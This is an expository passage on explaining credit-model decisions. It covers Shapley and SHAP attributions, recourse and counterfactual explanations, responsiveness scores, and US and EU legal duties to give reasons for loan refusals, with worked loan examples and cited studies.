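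Explanations can also direct people to information that they were not using. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, tested this online with 421 people. Each estimated the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with a model's estimate. The researchers renamed two of the six features "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changed their scales, so the model could use them but participants could learn little from them. One group saw only the model's estimate, a second also saw its SHAP values, and a third saw both, with highlighting on the features that gave the model information missing from earlier participants' guesses.

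The estimate alone reduced the average error by 5.96 percentage points. Adding SHAP values made no difference (5.88 points), but the version with highlighting reduced the error by 6.94 points. The SHAP values were equally faithful in both displays. The highlighting added information about what people tend to miss, which cannot be derived from the model alone.

Guo, Wu and colleagues also tested a model that used only the four features people could understand, so people had less to learn from it. With this model, the highlighted display reduced the error by 5.31 points, less than the 5.96-point average for the model's three displays. Highlighting therefore seems to help only if the model contains information that people lack. The researchers designed the task to give the model this advantage, and they leave tests in real workplaces to future work.

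### Useful without being faithful, and faithful without being useful

An explanation can improve decisions by persuading people to follow the model more often, but whether it does depends on whether the person or the model is more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which an AI with 73% accuracy advised people on two tasks. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

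If an explanation were so convincing that everyone accepted every prediction, accuracy would be 73% in both tasks, whether or not the explanation was true. That is 4 points higher for the reviews and 17 points lower for the birds. A bank that measured only average accuracy on the reviews would conclude that the explanation was useful, but would later find that it did harm when the model got worse or the staff got better.

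Faithfulness matters more when people need to decide which predictions to reject. An explanation helps them do this only if it looks different when the model is wrong. A faithful attribution can reveal an error by showing that the prediction depends on something irrelevant. An unfaithful one could reveal it only by coincidence, or if its designer already knew which predictions were wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine such a system, which highlights punctuation when its prediction is wrong.

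A faithful explanation is useful only if the reader can recognise what is wrong and act on it. The bone-density heatmaps pointed to the model's fault, but clinicians would have had to interpret them correctly. In the curve experiment, more than half of the participants with perfect heatmaps still made fewer than 16 correct predictions out of 20. And if a model is right for reasons its users already know, a faithful explanation may not change any of their decisions.

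A bank can test which of these situations it is in using past cases with known outcomes. It could randomly assign staff to see predictions alone, with attributions, or with deliberately scrambled attributions. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar check, in which researchers shuffled the contributions among the features without telling the clinicians. The bank should count correct decisions separately for cases where the model was right and where it was wrong. If real attributions lead staff to accept more of both the right and the wrong predictions, their effect is mainly persuasive. If real attributions help staff reject wrong predictions and scrambled ones do not, the bank has good evidence that staff are using information about the model from the scores.

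## Whether changing the named features changes the outcome

The person affected by a decision and the person making it need different things from an attribution. An applicant refused a loan cannot run the bank's model, and she usually wants to know what would get her approved next time. Recourse is a change she can make to turn the refusal into an approval.

Suppose again that the bank in the loan example refuses anyone with a score of 6 or more. The applicant scores 9.5, and the bank tells her its reasons are the two features with the highest Shapley values, delinquency (3) and recent inquiries (2.5).

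| What she removes | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 6.5 | Refused |
| Recent inquiries | 7 | Refused |
| Delinquency and recent inquiries | 4 | Approved |
| Short credit history | 5.5 | Approved |
| High credit use | 5.5 | Approved |

Addressing only one of the bank's two reasons would not get her approved, but changing either of the two features the bank left out would. The Shapley values are still correct, but they split 4 joint points between those two features. Removing either feature would eliminate all 4 points. The bank's list could help her if she addressed both reasons, but it doesn't show that she has to.

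She cannot make some of these changes. Her credit history will lengthen only with time, and she cannot undo an overdue payment, though she can have a false entry corrected. Her quickest option is to use less credit. With the other features at 1, her score is $5.5 + 4u$, so she has to cut her credit use $u$ to less than an eighth of its present level. She could work this out from the gradient of 4 only if she also knew her score, the threshold and that the score falls at a steady rate as she uses less credit.

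### Explaining a score and explaining a decision

A feature can have the highest score in an attribution and no effect at all on the decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, give an example with three yes-or-no features and the score

$$a + b + 10ac + 10bc.$$

The system acts if the score is at least 1. When all three features are present, the score is 22, and the Shapley values are 6 for $a$, 6 for $b$ and 10 for $c$. But $c$ adds to the score only when $a$ or $b$ is present, and either of those alone is enough for the system to act. Changing $c$ therefore never changes what the system does.

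An obvious repair is to compute Shapley values for the decision, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. For the loan applicant, this gives the same scores as the sufficiency method of Létoffé and colleagues, which ranks highest the two features that can each win approval alone. But Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that such scores still leave out how many features have to change. Suppose one bank refuses anyone with a short history or high credit use, and another refuses only people with both. For an applicant with both problems, each feature gets 1/2 at either bank, even though she has to remove both problems to be approved at the first bank and only one of them at the second.

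They found the same ambiguity in a simulated lender that used LendingClub data and refused applicants with a predicted default probability above 23%. If one applicant could change only her loan amount and income, bringing either to the average was enough for approval. When the researchers lowered the threshold by 2.5 percentage points, she needed to change both. In both cases, the Shapley values of the decision were 0.5 for loan amount and 0.5 for income.

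*Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* (Greene, Martens and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a job application. Adding the programming language Python to the CV would have got the candidate an interview, but SHAP ranked Python below several other features.

### Reasons without recourse

Many lenders explain refusals to applicants by listing the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) calls these explanations "reasons without recourse" when applicants cannot gain approval by changing the listed features. The paper measures how often this happens by calculating how responsive the decision is to each feature.

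The calculation starts with rules about what people can change. Age cannot change at will, for example, and nobody can both own and rent the same home. Some changes bring others with them, so if an account becomes two years older, its holder does too. Within these rules, a program lists every record that the applicant $x$ could reach by acting on feature $j$. This list is the reachable set $R_j(x)$. The program then runs the model on each record, and the responsiveness score is the share that the model approves:

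$$\mu_j(x) = \frac{\text{number of records in } R_j(x) \text{ that the model approves}}{\text{number of records in } R_j(x)}.$$

In one example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her with two loans or with none, but not with one, so the number of loans has a responsiveness score of 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always get her approved, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because she cannot change it. If a feature has too many possible values to list, the program uses a random sample of them.

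Suppose the applicant with a score of 9.5 can reduce her credit use to any of ten levels, from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Only the two lowest levels bring her score below 6, so credit use has a responsiveness score of 0.2. Inquiries have a responsiveness score of 0, because removing them all still leaves her at 7. The 0.2 is the chance that a randomly chosen reduction succeeds, but an applicant who knew the target would not choose at random. The only feature that would help her can therefore have a low responsiveness score.

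Cheon and colleagues applied the measure to HELOC, a home equity credit dataset with 5,842 people and 43 features. Their logistic regression refused 56.1% of these people. For each refused applicant, they listed the four highest-scoring features. In 92.7% of the LIME lists and 77.3% of the SHAP lists, the applicant could not have gained approval by changing just one of the four features.

No method could have avoided all of these failures, because only 41.0% of refused applicants could have been approved by changing one feature. Another 36.8% needed to change two or more, and 22.2% had no route to approval. SHAP named at least one feature that would have been enough to change alone for 22.7% of refused applicants, or 55% of those who had such a feature. LIME did so for 7.3%, or 18% of those who had one. The table gives the corresponding results for logistic regression on all three datasets,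 as percentages of refused applicants.

| Dataset | One change could win approval | SHAP list names such a feature | LIME list names such a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 41.0 | 22.7 | 7.3 |
| German credit | 74.2 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4 | 53.2 | 34.5 |

The measure is strict when people need to make several changes. It would count the loan applicant's list of delinquency and inquiries as a failure, even though changing both would win approval. It is also lenient, because the rules exclude only changes that are impossible for everyone. They allow a higher income even for an applicant who cannot earn more, so the shares of people who could actually win approval are probably lower than those measured.

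Removing unchangeable features from the rankings did not help much. On HELOC, it raised the share of SHAP lists with a responsive feature from 22.7% to 29.7%. Even when people can change a feature, doing so may affect the decision too little or not at all.

Even a responsive feature can mislead if the list omits the direction and amount of change. In a test using finer-grained data from Give Me Some Credit, a gradient-boosted model refused an applicant who was using 99% of her available credit. The model would approve her if she reduced this to 66%, but not if she reduced it to 55%. It would approve another applicant only if his monthly income fell by at least 581 from 4,100. Fewer than 7% of the lists from SHAP or LIME named even one responsive feature that had to change in the direction people would expect and led to approval at every value past some threshold.

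The share of refused applicants with no route to approval also depends on the model. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, it was 15.6% for logistic regression and 0.2% for a random forest. A lender that wants applicants to have recourse therefore has to consider this share when choosing a model, because no explanation can create a route that the model does not allow.

### Why similar people may need opposite advice

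In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved that for some continuous models, no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust. A method is recourse sensitive if its scores always point in a direction that leads to a good enough outcome, whenever the person can reach one. It is robust if its scores vary continuously, so that a small difference between two people never causes a jump in their explanations.

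Suppose a lender grants small unsecured loans of up to \$12,000 and secured loans from \$28,000, and refuses requests in between. Applicants can change the amount they ask for by at most \$10,000. Someone who asks for \$15,000 can go down to \$12,000 but not up to \$28,000, so her score for the loan amount has to be negative, meaning "ask for less". Someone who asks for \$25,000 can only reach the secured loans, so she needs a positive score. Applicants who ask for between \$18,000 and \$22,000 can reach either type of loan, so either sign would work.

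If the score varies continuously from negative to positive, it must be zero somewhere in that middle range. An applicant at that point gets no direction, although she could succeed by asking for either less or more. Every applicant can get a direction only if the score jumps between negative and positive. People who ask for \$19,900 and \$20,100 might then get opposite recommendations, both of them correct.

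Fokkema and colleagues show that the problem arises even for a function as simple as $f(x)=x^2$. A person at 0 can raise the output by moving in either direction, but the gradient there is 0. The paper also describes a program that accepts a profile picture if the squared difference in brightness between the person and the background is large enough. If the two are equally bright, either darkening or lightening the background would work, but the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline all assign 0 to every pixel.

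This result covers more methods than the guessing theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns complete and linear attributions. It also applies to explanations that recommend a specific change, because they too give one number per feature.

Fokkema and colleagues discuss several ways to deal with jumps in the advice. First, a provider can accept them, since recourse is the main purpose. The jumps may occur at only a few points, but everyone close to such a point has a near neighbour who gets very different advice. Second, the provider can use a simpler model. If any mixture of two acceptable applications is also acceptable, as with a linear model, the nearest acceptable application varies continuously and gives a robust direction. Third, the provider can explain the decision in terms of more abstract features, such as the contrast in a photograph instead of the brightness of each pixel.

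The fourth option is to tell people all the directions of change that work. The applicant who asks for \$20,000 would learn that she could ask for \$8,000 less or \$8,000 more. This seems the most useful to her because she can choose, and the lender doesn't have to leave out one of the options by giving a single number.

### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) recommends that a counterfactual explanation change the input as little as possible, so that it describes the closest world in which the outcome would differ. Fernández-Loría and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a set of features that reverses the decision when changed and that contains no smaller set that would also reverse it. The loan applicant has three such explanations, the three approved changes in the first table. Unlike Shapley values, these sets show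 which changes are sufficient and which must be made together.

Counterfactual explanations, like attributions, depend on the choice of reference values. One applicant in the LendingClub study asked for \$28,000 and was refused. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues replaced features with their averages, one explanation for the refusal was that the loan was \$16,122 too large. When they instead used the values expected of similar applicants whom the system would approve, the only explanation was that his income was \$32,568 lower than expected.

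Turning a feature into an action raises further problems. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies four assumptions behind explanations that highlight a few features.

The first assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to an action the person can take. Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands of dollars to twice her years in her current job, and approves totals of at least 60. An applicant with \$48,000 and four years has a total of 56, and the explanation is that she needed \$4,000 more. If she takes a new job that pays \$5,000 more, her years fall to zero and her total falls to 53. If she stays for another year and gets a rise of \$2,000, half the recommended increase, her total is 60 and the lender approves her. The explanation was correct about the formula, but it assumed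 that her income would change while her years in the job stayed the same, and both actions change her years too.

The second assumption is that the training data can show which changes are comparable. To find the "closest" approved application, a program has to decide how much income equals a year of employment. A year might equal \$5,000 based on one lender's data and \$10,000 based on another's, so the two lenders could recommend different changes to the same applicant. Neither figure measures how much money, time or effort a change would require of the applicant.

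The third is that the decision can be separated from the rest of her life. She may want a new job for its health insurance, regardless of how it affects her credit application. If the explanation mentions only income, she may not know that changing jobs will count against her.

The fourth assumption is that the model is stable, moves steadily in one direction and has only two outcomes. Lenders retrain their models, so a change that would have worked in March may fail in September. Barocas and colleagues mention a proposal to treat the explanation as a promise that the lender has to keep even after retraining. An applicant can also stay in a job too long if the model favours two to four years over five. And advice that leads to a loan at a high interest rate is of little use to someone who wants a low one.

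A lender could solve some of these problems by learning more about each applicant's circumstances, but Barocas and colleagues point out that this would invade her privacy for the sake of her autonomy. It could instead offer her many options or let her try out changes, but then she or a competitor might reconstruct the model. If the lender selects the options itself, it can choose those that suit its interests. Greene and colleagues imagine a platform where advertisers bid to appear beside explanations, so that an ad for a Python course might appear beside advice to learn Python. They warn that a provider could then add unnecessary features to an explanation because advertisers will pay to appear beside them.

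### Attributions designed for recourse

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) presents CF-SHAP, a method meant to make attributions more useful as a guide to changing the outcome while keeping their simple form. CF-SHAP computes ordinary Shapley values but uses a different baseline for each applicant, such as the 100 most similar past customers whom the model would approve. It also gives each feature a direction. If these customers have a higher average income than the applicant, the direction for income is up.

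Suppose the loan applicant's two nearest approved customers each differ from her in only one feature, one with a long history and the other with low credit use. Her short history gets all 4 points in the first comparison, and her high credit use gets all 4 in the second. On average, each of these features gets 2 points and delinquency and inquiries get 0, so the two features that could each get her approved if changed alone now rank highest. But she still cannot tell from the two scores of 2 whether she needs to change one feature or both, and her history is just as hard to change as before.

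To test CF-SHAP, Albini and colleagues simulated applicants who changed only the highest-scoring features, in the suggested directions, until the decision changed. They measured the size of the change by how far the applicant moved through the ranks of other customers on each feature. On HELOC, LendingClub and a wine-quality dataset, CF-SHAP led to a smaller change more often than a larger one, compared with SHAP using three common baselines.

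This result is relative, so it does not show how many applicants could reach approval by following the scores. CF-SHAP also used directions of change computed for each applicant, while ordinary SHAP used one general direction per feature, taken from correlations in the training data. Some of CF-SHAP's advantage may therefore come from the directions instead of the scores. The simulated applicants also changed features directly, so raising an applicant's income never reduced her years of employment.

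### Changing the prediction or changing the risk

All the methods so far target the model's output, which can change while the real outcome it is meant to predict stays the same. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* acknowledges that counterfactual statements describe only a system's beliefs, "which need not reflect reality".

Suppose the working version of the loan model subtracts 8 to get the log-odds of default. The applicant's 9.5 then corresponds to an 82% risk of default, and the threshold of 6 to about 12%. A week before she applies again, she borrows from her brother to clear her credit card. The model's estimate falls to about 8% and the bank approves her. Her brother does not report to the credit bureaus, but she owes as much as before, so her actual risk may hardly have changed.

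The model learned from customers who happened to have low credit use, many of whom had money to spare. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, use a lawn sprinkler to explain the difference between observing something and bringing it about. Seeing that the sprinkler has run for ten minutes is evidence about the season, and so about how much rain to expect, but switching it on deliberately for ten minutes gives no such evidence. Similarly, low credit use can be a sign of sound finances without helping to produce them.

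Two proposed kinds of recourse use causal knowledge. Karimi and colleagues recommend actions instead of feature values. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Singh, Dourish and colleagues, 2021) summarises their proposal as a search for the easiest actions in a world whose laws are described by a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each feature responds to others. In the employment example, one equation would reset the applicant's years in the job after a move, so the method would not recommend moving. In 2023, König and colleagues went further with improvement-focused recourse, which requires that the action improve the real outcome.

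| Approach | What the applicant does | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | Changes some features while the rest stay fixed | The model approves her |
| Causal recourse | Takes an action, and other features respond | The model approves her |
| Improvement-focused recourse | Takes an action, and other features respond | She becomes more likely to repay |

Borrowing from her brother passes the first two tests but fails the third. The third test is also useful to the bank, because if many applicants paid off their cards with hidden loans, credit use would stop predicting default and the bank would have to retrain its model.

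Causes are hard to establish because a bank's records show which customers repaid, but not what would have happened if they had acted differently. Cheon and colleagues note that causal assumptions are hard to check for an individual. Their responsiveness scores avoid most of this problem by using only effects that are certain, such as an account ageing along with its holder. But the scores cannot show whether a change makes anyone a better borrower.

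People seem to want advice in terms of actions. Singh and colleagues asked 54 people to act as loan officers and rank three explanations in each of 15 scenarios. About half of the first choices named a specific action, such as paying off a car loan. Another 26% named a general kind of action, such as reducing debt, and 24% gave only the required value, such as an income above \$42,000. Participants ranked what they would tell a customer, and nobody carried out the advice, so the study does not show which kind of explanation leads to more approvals.

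### The defence that attributions are not advice

One reply to these findings is that attributions were never meant for the task at which they failed. Fernández-Loría and colleagues say that their criticism is not an indictment of importance scores, which "were not designed to explain system decisions". The 3 points for delinquency correctly explain why the applicant's score was higher than the baseline's. Some philosophers also argue that helping people understand a decision matters more than telling them how to reverse it.

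Barocas and colleagues further support this reply by separating two purposes. An explanation can justify a decision by naming what counted most against the applicant, or guide her by naming what she could most easily change. The two can conflict. Advice to use less credit leaves out the delinquency, so if the bank recorded an overdue payment by mistake, she would not learn that it lowered her score by 3 points. Guidance can also hide the influence of something she cannot change, such as her race, and leave her believing that the outcome was under her control.

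Cheon and colleagues propose withholding explanations from people who have no way to get approved and notifying developers or regulators instead, which raises the same conflict. This would spare applicants wasted effort. But someone refused because of her age has a strong interest in knowing that, precisely because she cannot change her age.

The defence succeeds for the scores but not for every use of them. A lender that has to give reasons and gives an applicant "overdue payments" and "recent inquiries" can expect her to try to fix those two things. If the lender means them only as a record of what counted against her, it should say so. It can also use the model to find out what would have changed the decision. The five runs in the first table would be enough for the lender to tell her that paying off her overdue debts alone would not get her the loan.

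## Attributions as legally required reasons

A US lender that refuses the loan applicant has to give her its reasons if she asks for them. Congress added this duty in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which it had passed in 1974 to prohibit lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. It also extended the Act in 1976 to race, religion, age and other characteristics. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give specific reasons, including the principal ones, so it can't simply write that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

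Shanklin and colleagues identify several purposes behind this duty. Lawmakers expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. Lawmakers also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short, so that they could improve their applications or correct errors in their records. An attribution that serves one of these purposes may not serve the others.

### What counts as a principal reason

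The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, publishes the official interpretation of the duty. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered. A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and must include every one that was a principal reason. The law thus requires the reasons to be faithful, whether or not they are plausible. For example, if the age of the applicant's car was an actual reason, the lender has to name it, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

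It requires much less detail. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, and doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The CFPB doesn't set a fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

A lender that copies its reasons from an attribution could break either accuracy rule. It might name a factor that its system did not score, because conditional Shapley values can credit a feature that the model never uses. It might also leave out a principal reason, because even interventional Shapley values can be zero for a feature that determined the result.

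The reasons a lender gives must reflect what decided the case, which is not always the score. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses her after reading the file, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If a past bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name the bankruptcy. A separate law may require the lender to disclose the key factors behind a credit score, but passing these on is not enough, because they do not explain the lender's own decision.

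The CFPB does not insist on one method for choosing reasons, but it describes two that comply. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. It then names the factors on which she fell furthest below. Suppose a scorecard has a pass mark of 70:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
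|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 20 | 30 | 32 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 13 | 25 |
| Income | 25 | 28 | 30 |
| Total | 55 | 71 | 87 |

The applicant loses the most points on her payment record (10) when compared with people who barely passed, but on her credit history (15) when compared with all applicants. The lender could lawfully use either comparison, so the law allows different principal reasons for the same refusal.

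For a scorecard that adds up points, Shapley values reproduce these shortfalls exactly if the lender uses the same group of applicants as the baseline. One can therefore argue that attributions extend an accepted practice to more complicated models. But when factors have joint effects, no factor has points of its own to compare, and the official examples no longer determine which reasons the lender should give.

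### The notice duty since 2025

In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular on credit decisions that rely on complex algorithms. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB's position was that a lender cannot excuse a breach by claiming that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. A 2023 circular covered the proper use of sample notice forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew both on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents it withdrew while reviewing its guidance. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawal may not be final.

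Lenders no longer have the CFPB's guidance on algorithms, but they must still give reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and the regulation. The CFPB then amended the regulation through *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April. It removes the "effects test", under which someone could challenge a neutral lending policy because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. It leaves the section on notices unchanged, and one of its revised comments still directs lenders to that section. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, an overview of the regulation, also still lists notification of adverse action among the topics covered.

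The amendment does affect how a notice can help prevent discrimination. Under the new rule, using a neutral factor breaches the Act only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disfavour people with a protected characteristic. An attribution may show that a model used postcodes, but it cannot show why the lender included them.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair and colleagues compare a refused applicant with an approved reference customer and take the factors with the largest Baseline Shapley values as the principal reasons for the refusal. Their example uses simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers with ten features. A hypothetical bank refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 25%. One refused applicant has a probability of 29.4%, while the reference customer, who has favourable values on every feature, has 1.6%. Length of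 credit history accounts for 59.5% of the 3.24 gap in log-odds between them, inquiries over the past 12 months for 31.2%, and credit card inquiries over 24 months for 5.7%.

Two of those features measure nearly the same thing, so Nair and colleagues merge the correlated features and repeat the calculation with five groups. Credit history now accounts for 59.4% and inquiries for 36.2%, and these become the two reasons. Merging also avoids some unrealistic combinations of values, such as many inquiries in the past year but none in the past two.

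*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* describes two complications with groups. First, a group's Shapley value need not equal the sum of its members' values. Suppose two late-payment measures and high credit use together add 6 points, but only when all three are present. As separate features they get 2 points each, so late payment gets 4 in total. If the lender merges the two late-payment measures, late payment and credit use get 3 each. Second, a high score for a group such as "revolving credit" does not show whether the balance is too high or the credit limit too low, so the lender still has to find out which to name.

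Nair and colleagues also restrict the model. For six of the ten features, they allow the predicted risk to move in only one direction, so that more overdue accounts, for example, can never lower it. They argue that a lender cannot give reasonable explanations from a model that violates such expectations. The restriction did not reduce performance in their test. On a measure where guessing gives 0.5, the restricted network scored 0.797 on new customers and an unrestricted one scored 0.787.

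They object to tree models too, because the predicted risk can jump between two almost identical applicants. A smooth model removes the jump in the score, but any approval threshold can still give two almost identical applicants different decisions.

### Which approved customer to compare with

The reference customer in that demonstration is far safer than the bank requires. The 25% threshold corresponds to log-odds of −1.10, and the applicant is at −0.88, so she missed approval by 0.22. The reference customer is at −4.12, so about 93% of the gap that the attribution divides lies between a barely acceptable customer and an excellent one.

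Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval line. A notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and one of the CFPB's examples uses people who were only just approved. The notice is also meant to educate the applicant by showing her where she fell short of qualifying, which a comparison with an ideal customer does poorly. The law does not require a near reference, however, since the CFPB also accepts a comparison with all applicants.

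The Wells Fargo procedure allows for this choice. Nair and colleagues discuss using the nearest point on the approval line, but they see two difficulties. The line is estimated from data, and a lender may struggle to explain to customers why each was compared with a different point.

Several references may also be equally near. The loan applicant's two nearest approved customers each differ from her in one feature, so comparing her with one gives credit history as the sole reason, and comparing her with the other gives credit use. The scores add up to the gap in both cases, but that does not show that either reference was appropriate, and a lender could choose the more convenient one.

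### Why the law does not settle joint effects

Shanklin and colleagues devised the loan example to test how the procedure treats joint effects. With a baseline of zeros, a two-reason notice lists delinquency and inquiries. If the credit bureau has misreported the applicant's credit use, correcting that entry alone would get her approved, but the notice gives her no reason to check it.

The notice could instead name the factors that would lower the score most if corrected one at a time. This works here, but it fails if either a short history or high credit use is enough on its own to trigger the whole 4-point penalty. Correcting only one of them then leaves the score unchanged, so the notice omits the penalty, whereas Shapley values at least reflect it by assigning 2 points to each factor.

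Dividing joint effects avoids counting the same points twice, which matters when a lender publishes amounts that should add up. But a credit notice lists only the names of factors, so the applicant never sees a total, and Regulation B does not define a principal reason as one with a large share of some gap. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender has to justify using these shares to decide what it discloses, and that the law's purposes do not provide a ready-made rule to replace them.

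In this small example, the lender could avoid the problem by naming all four factors, but a lender whose model has hundreds of features has to choose which ones to name.

### How commercial tools performed

Lenders often buy explanation software. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), the non-profit research organisation FinRegLab and researchers from Stanford University evaluated tools from seven companies and some open-source tools. All the companies explained the same four credit models, which ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of features. Four companies also supplied their own models. The data came from a representative sample of US consumers between 2009 and 2017.

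The researchers checked whether applicants who resembled a refused person on the named features were also likely to be refused. They also changed the named features in a favourable direction and checked whether the predicted risk fell more than when they changed random features, or features closely correlated with the named ones. Some tools passed these tests reliably, but the features named by others did no better than the correlated features, or even the random ones. The difference between the best and worst tools was larger for complex models.

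The good tools largely agreed, though sometimes only after the researchers grouped related features. A complex model may treat mortgage payments that are 30, 60 and 90 days late as three separate features, and two tools can pick different ones. Most such disagreements disappeared when the researchers counted all three as "mortgage delinquency", which is probably how a notice would describe them.

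A tool can calculate correctly and still fail the random benchmark. In the loan example, removing the two features with the highest Shapley values lowers the score by 5.5, while removing a random pair lowers it by 6.1 on average, so the correct Shapley ranking would fail. Removing either of the two joint features is enough to lose their 4 points. Most random pairs include exactly one of them, so removing the pair also removes another feature's contribution.

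Passing these tests is also limited evidence of compliance. The credit bureau that supplied the data hid the descriptions of some features, so Blattner and colleagues could not examine how well a lender translates features into reasons that an applicant would understand. They also had no independent record of the true reasons, so they could only compare the tools with each other and with the benchmarks.

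The results were less encouraging for reducing discrimination. Some tools identified features that accounted for much of the disparity between groups, but when the researchers followed companies' recommendations to drop a few of these features, fairness hardly improved and the models predicted noticeably worse. Automated methods that made fairness a goal during training produced better compromises between fairness and predictive performance.

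### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

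The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If a company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

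That suggestion is closer to a counterfactual explanation than to an attribution. But the Court did not prescribe a method, so a lender could combine the two.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role that an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers certain high-risk systems, including those that assess a person's creditworthiness, though the Act excludes fraud detection from that category. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, as long as the decision was based on the system's output and significantly affected the person. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

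The Act, as adopted in 2024, made Article 86 apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. Those rules are in Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But Chapter III also determines which systems count as high-risk, so postponing it could leave the right without a clear scope in the meantime. Whether people can rely on Article 86 before December 2027 may therefore depend on the final amendments.

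### Principled reasons or uninformative ones

Nair and colleagues regard their method of finding the reasons for a refusal as principled and easy to explain to applicants. By contrast, Günther and colleagues in Tübingen find it "hard to imagine" that post-hoc explanations of single cases, in their current form, could be appropriate under the AI Act. They argue that, without further guarantees from the developer, a reader can deduce nothing tangible about the model from these explanations.

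The disagreement is partly about what a stated reason is for. Regulation B requires a lender to name the right factors, but not to show how the model behaves. An attribution can meet that standard and still be uninformative in the Tübingen sense. Article 86 requires a "meaningful" explanation, which could involve more than naming the right factors.

But a court would probably not measure meaning the way Günther and colleagues do. The complete formula of a credit model would be as informative as possible by their definition, because it rules out every other model, but the Court of Justice considers a complex formula insufficient because the person affected could not understand it. Conversely, a true statement that lower credit use would have led to approval might satisfy the Court, although Günther and colleagues prove that such a statement can leave a reader with almost as many possible models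 as before. Their theorems show what an applicant cannot infer from an explanation, but they cannot settle whether the law entitles her to infer it.

The two positions are closer in practice than they look. Günther and colleagues want lenders to disclose properties of the model, and Nair and colleagues already build in one such property by preventing the estimated risk from falling as overdue accounts rise. If the lender disclosed this restriction, an applicant would know that clearing an overdue account could not count against her, provided that nothing else in her file changed, but she would not know whether it would be enough for approval.

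### One refusal, several explanations

The purposes behind these laws call for different information about the same refusal:

| Purpose | What the reader needs | How the lender or an auditor can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring discrimination | Every important factor the lender used, including those nobody can change | Attributions with a suitable baseline, and tests that vary sensitive features across many applications |
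| Correcting errors | The recorded entries that mattered, with their values | The model's output after correcting each doubtful entry, alone and together with others |
| Improving an application | Changes that the applicant can make and that would lead to approval | A search through realistic changes |
| Contesting an automated decision | How the lender used her data, and which different data would have changed the result | A plain description of the procedure, with counterfactual examples |

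Attributions are most useful in the first row, but even there an applicant can learn little from a single notice. An applicant who reads "length of credit history" cannot tell whether the lender treated other people with short histories the same way. A regulator with access to the model and many applications can check this.

The brevity that Regulation B permits is a serious weakness when an applicant needs to correct an error. An applicant who reads "credit use" on a notice cannot tell that the lender recorded her balance as \$9,000 when she owes \$900. If the lender printed the recorded value beside each reason, she could spot the mistake without understanding the model.

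Helping applicants improve takes the most additional work, because tests of feature responsiveness showed that changing the factors that counted most against an applicant often would not win approval. One list of four feature names cannot serve every purpose. A lender could instead state the principal reasons, with the values it recorded, and separately list the changes that would have led to approval. Regulation B requires only the reasons, but the second list is close to what the Court of Justice suggested.
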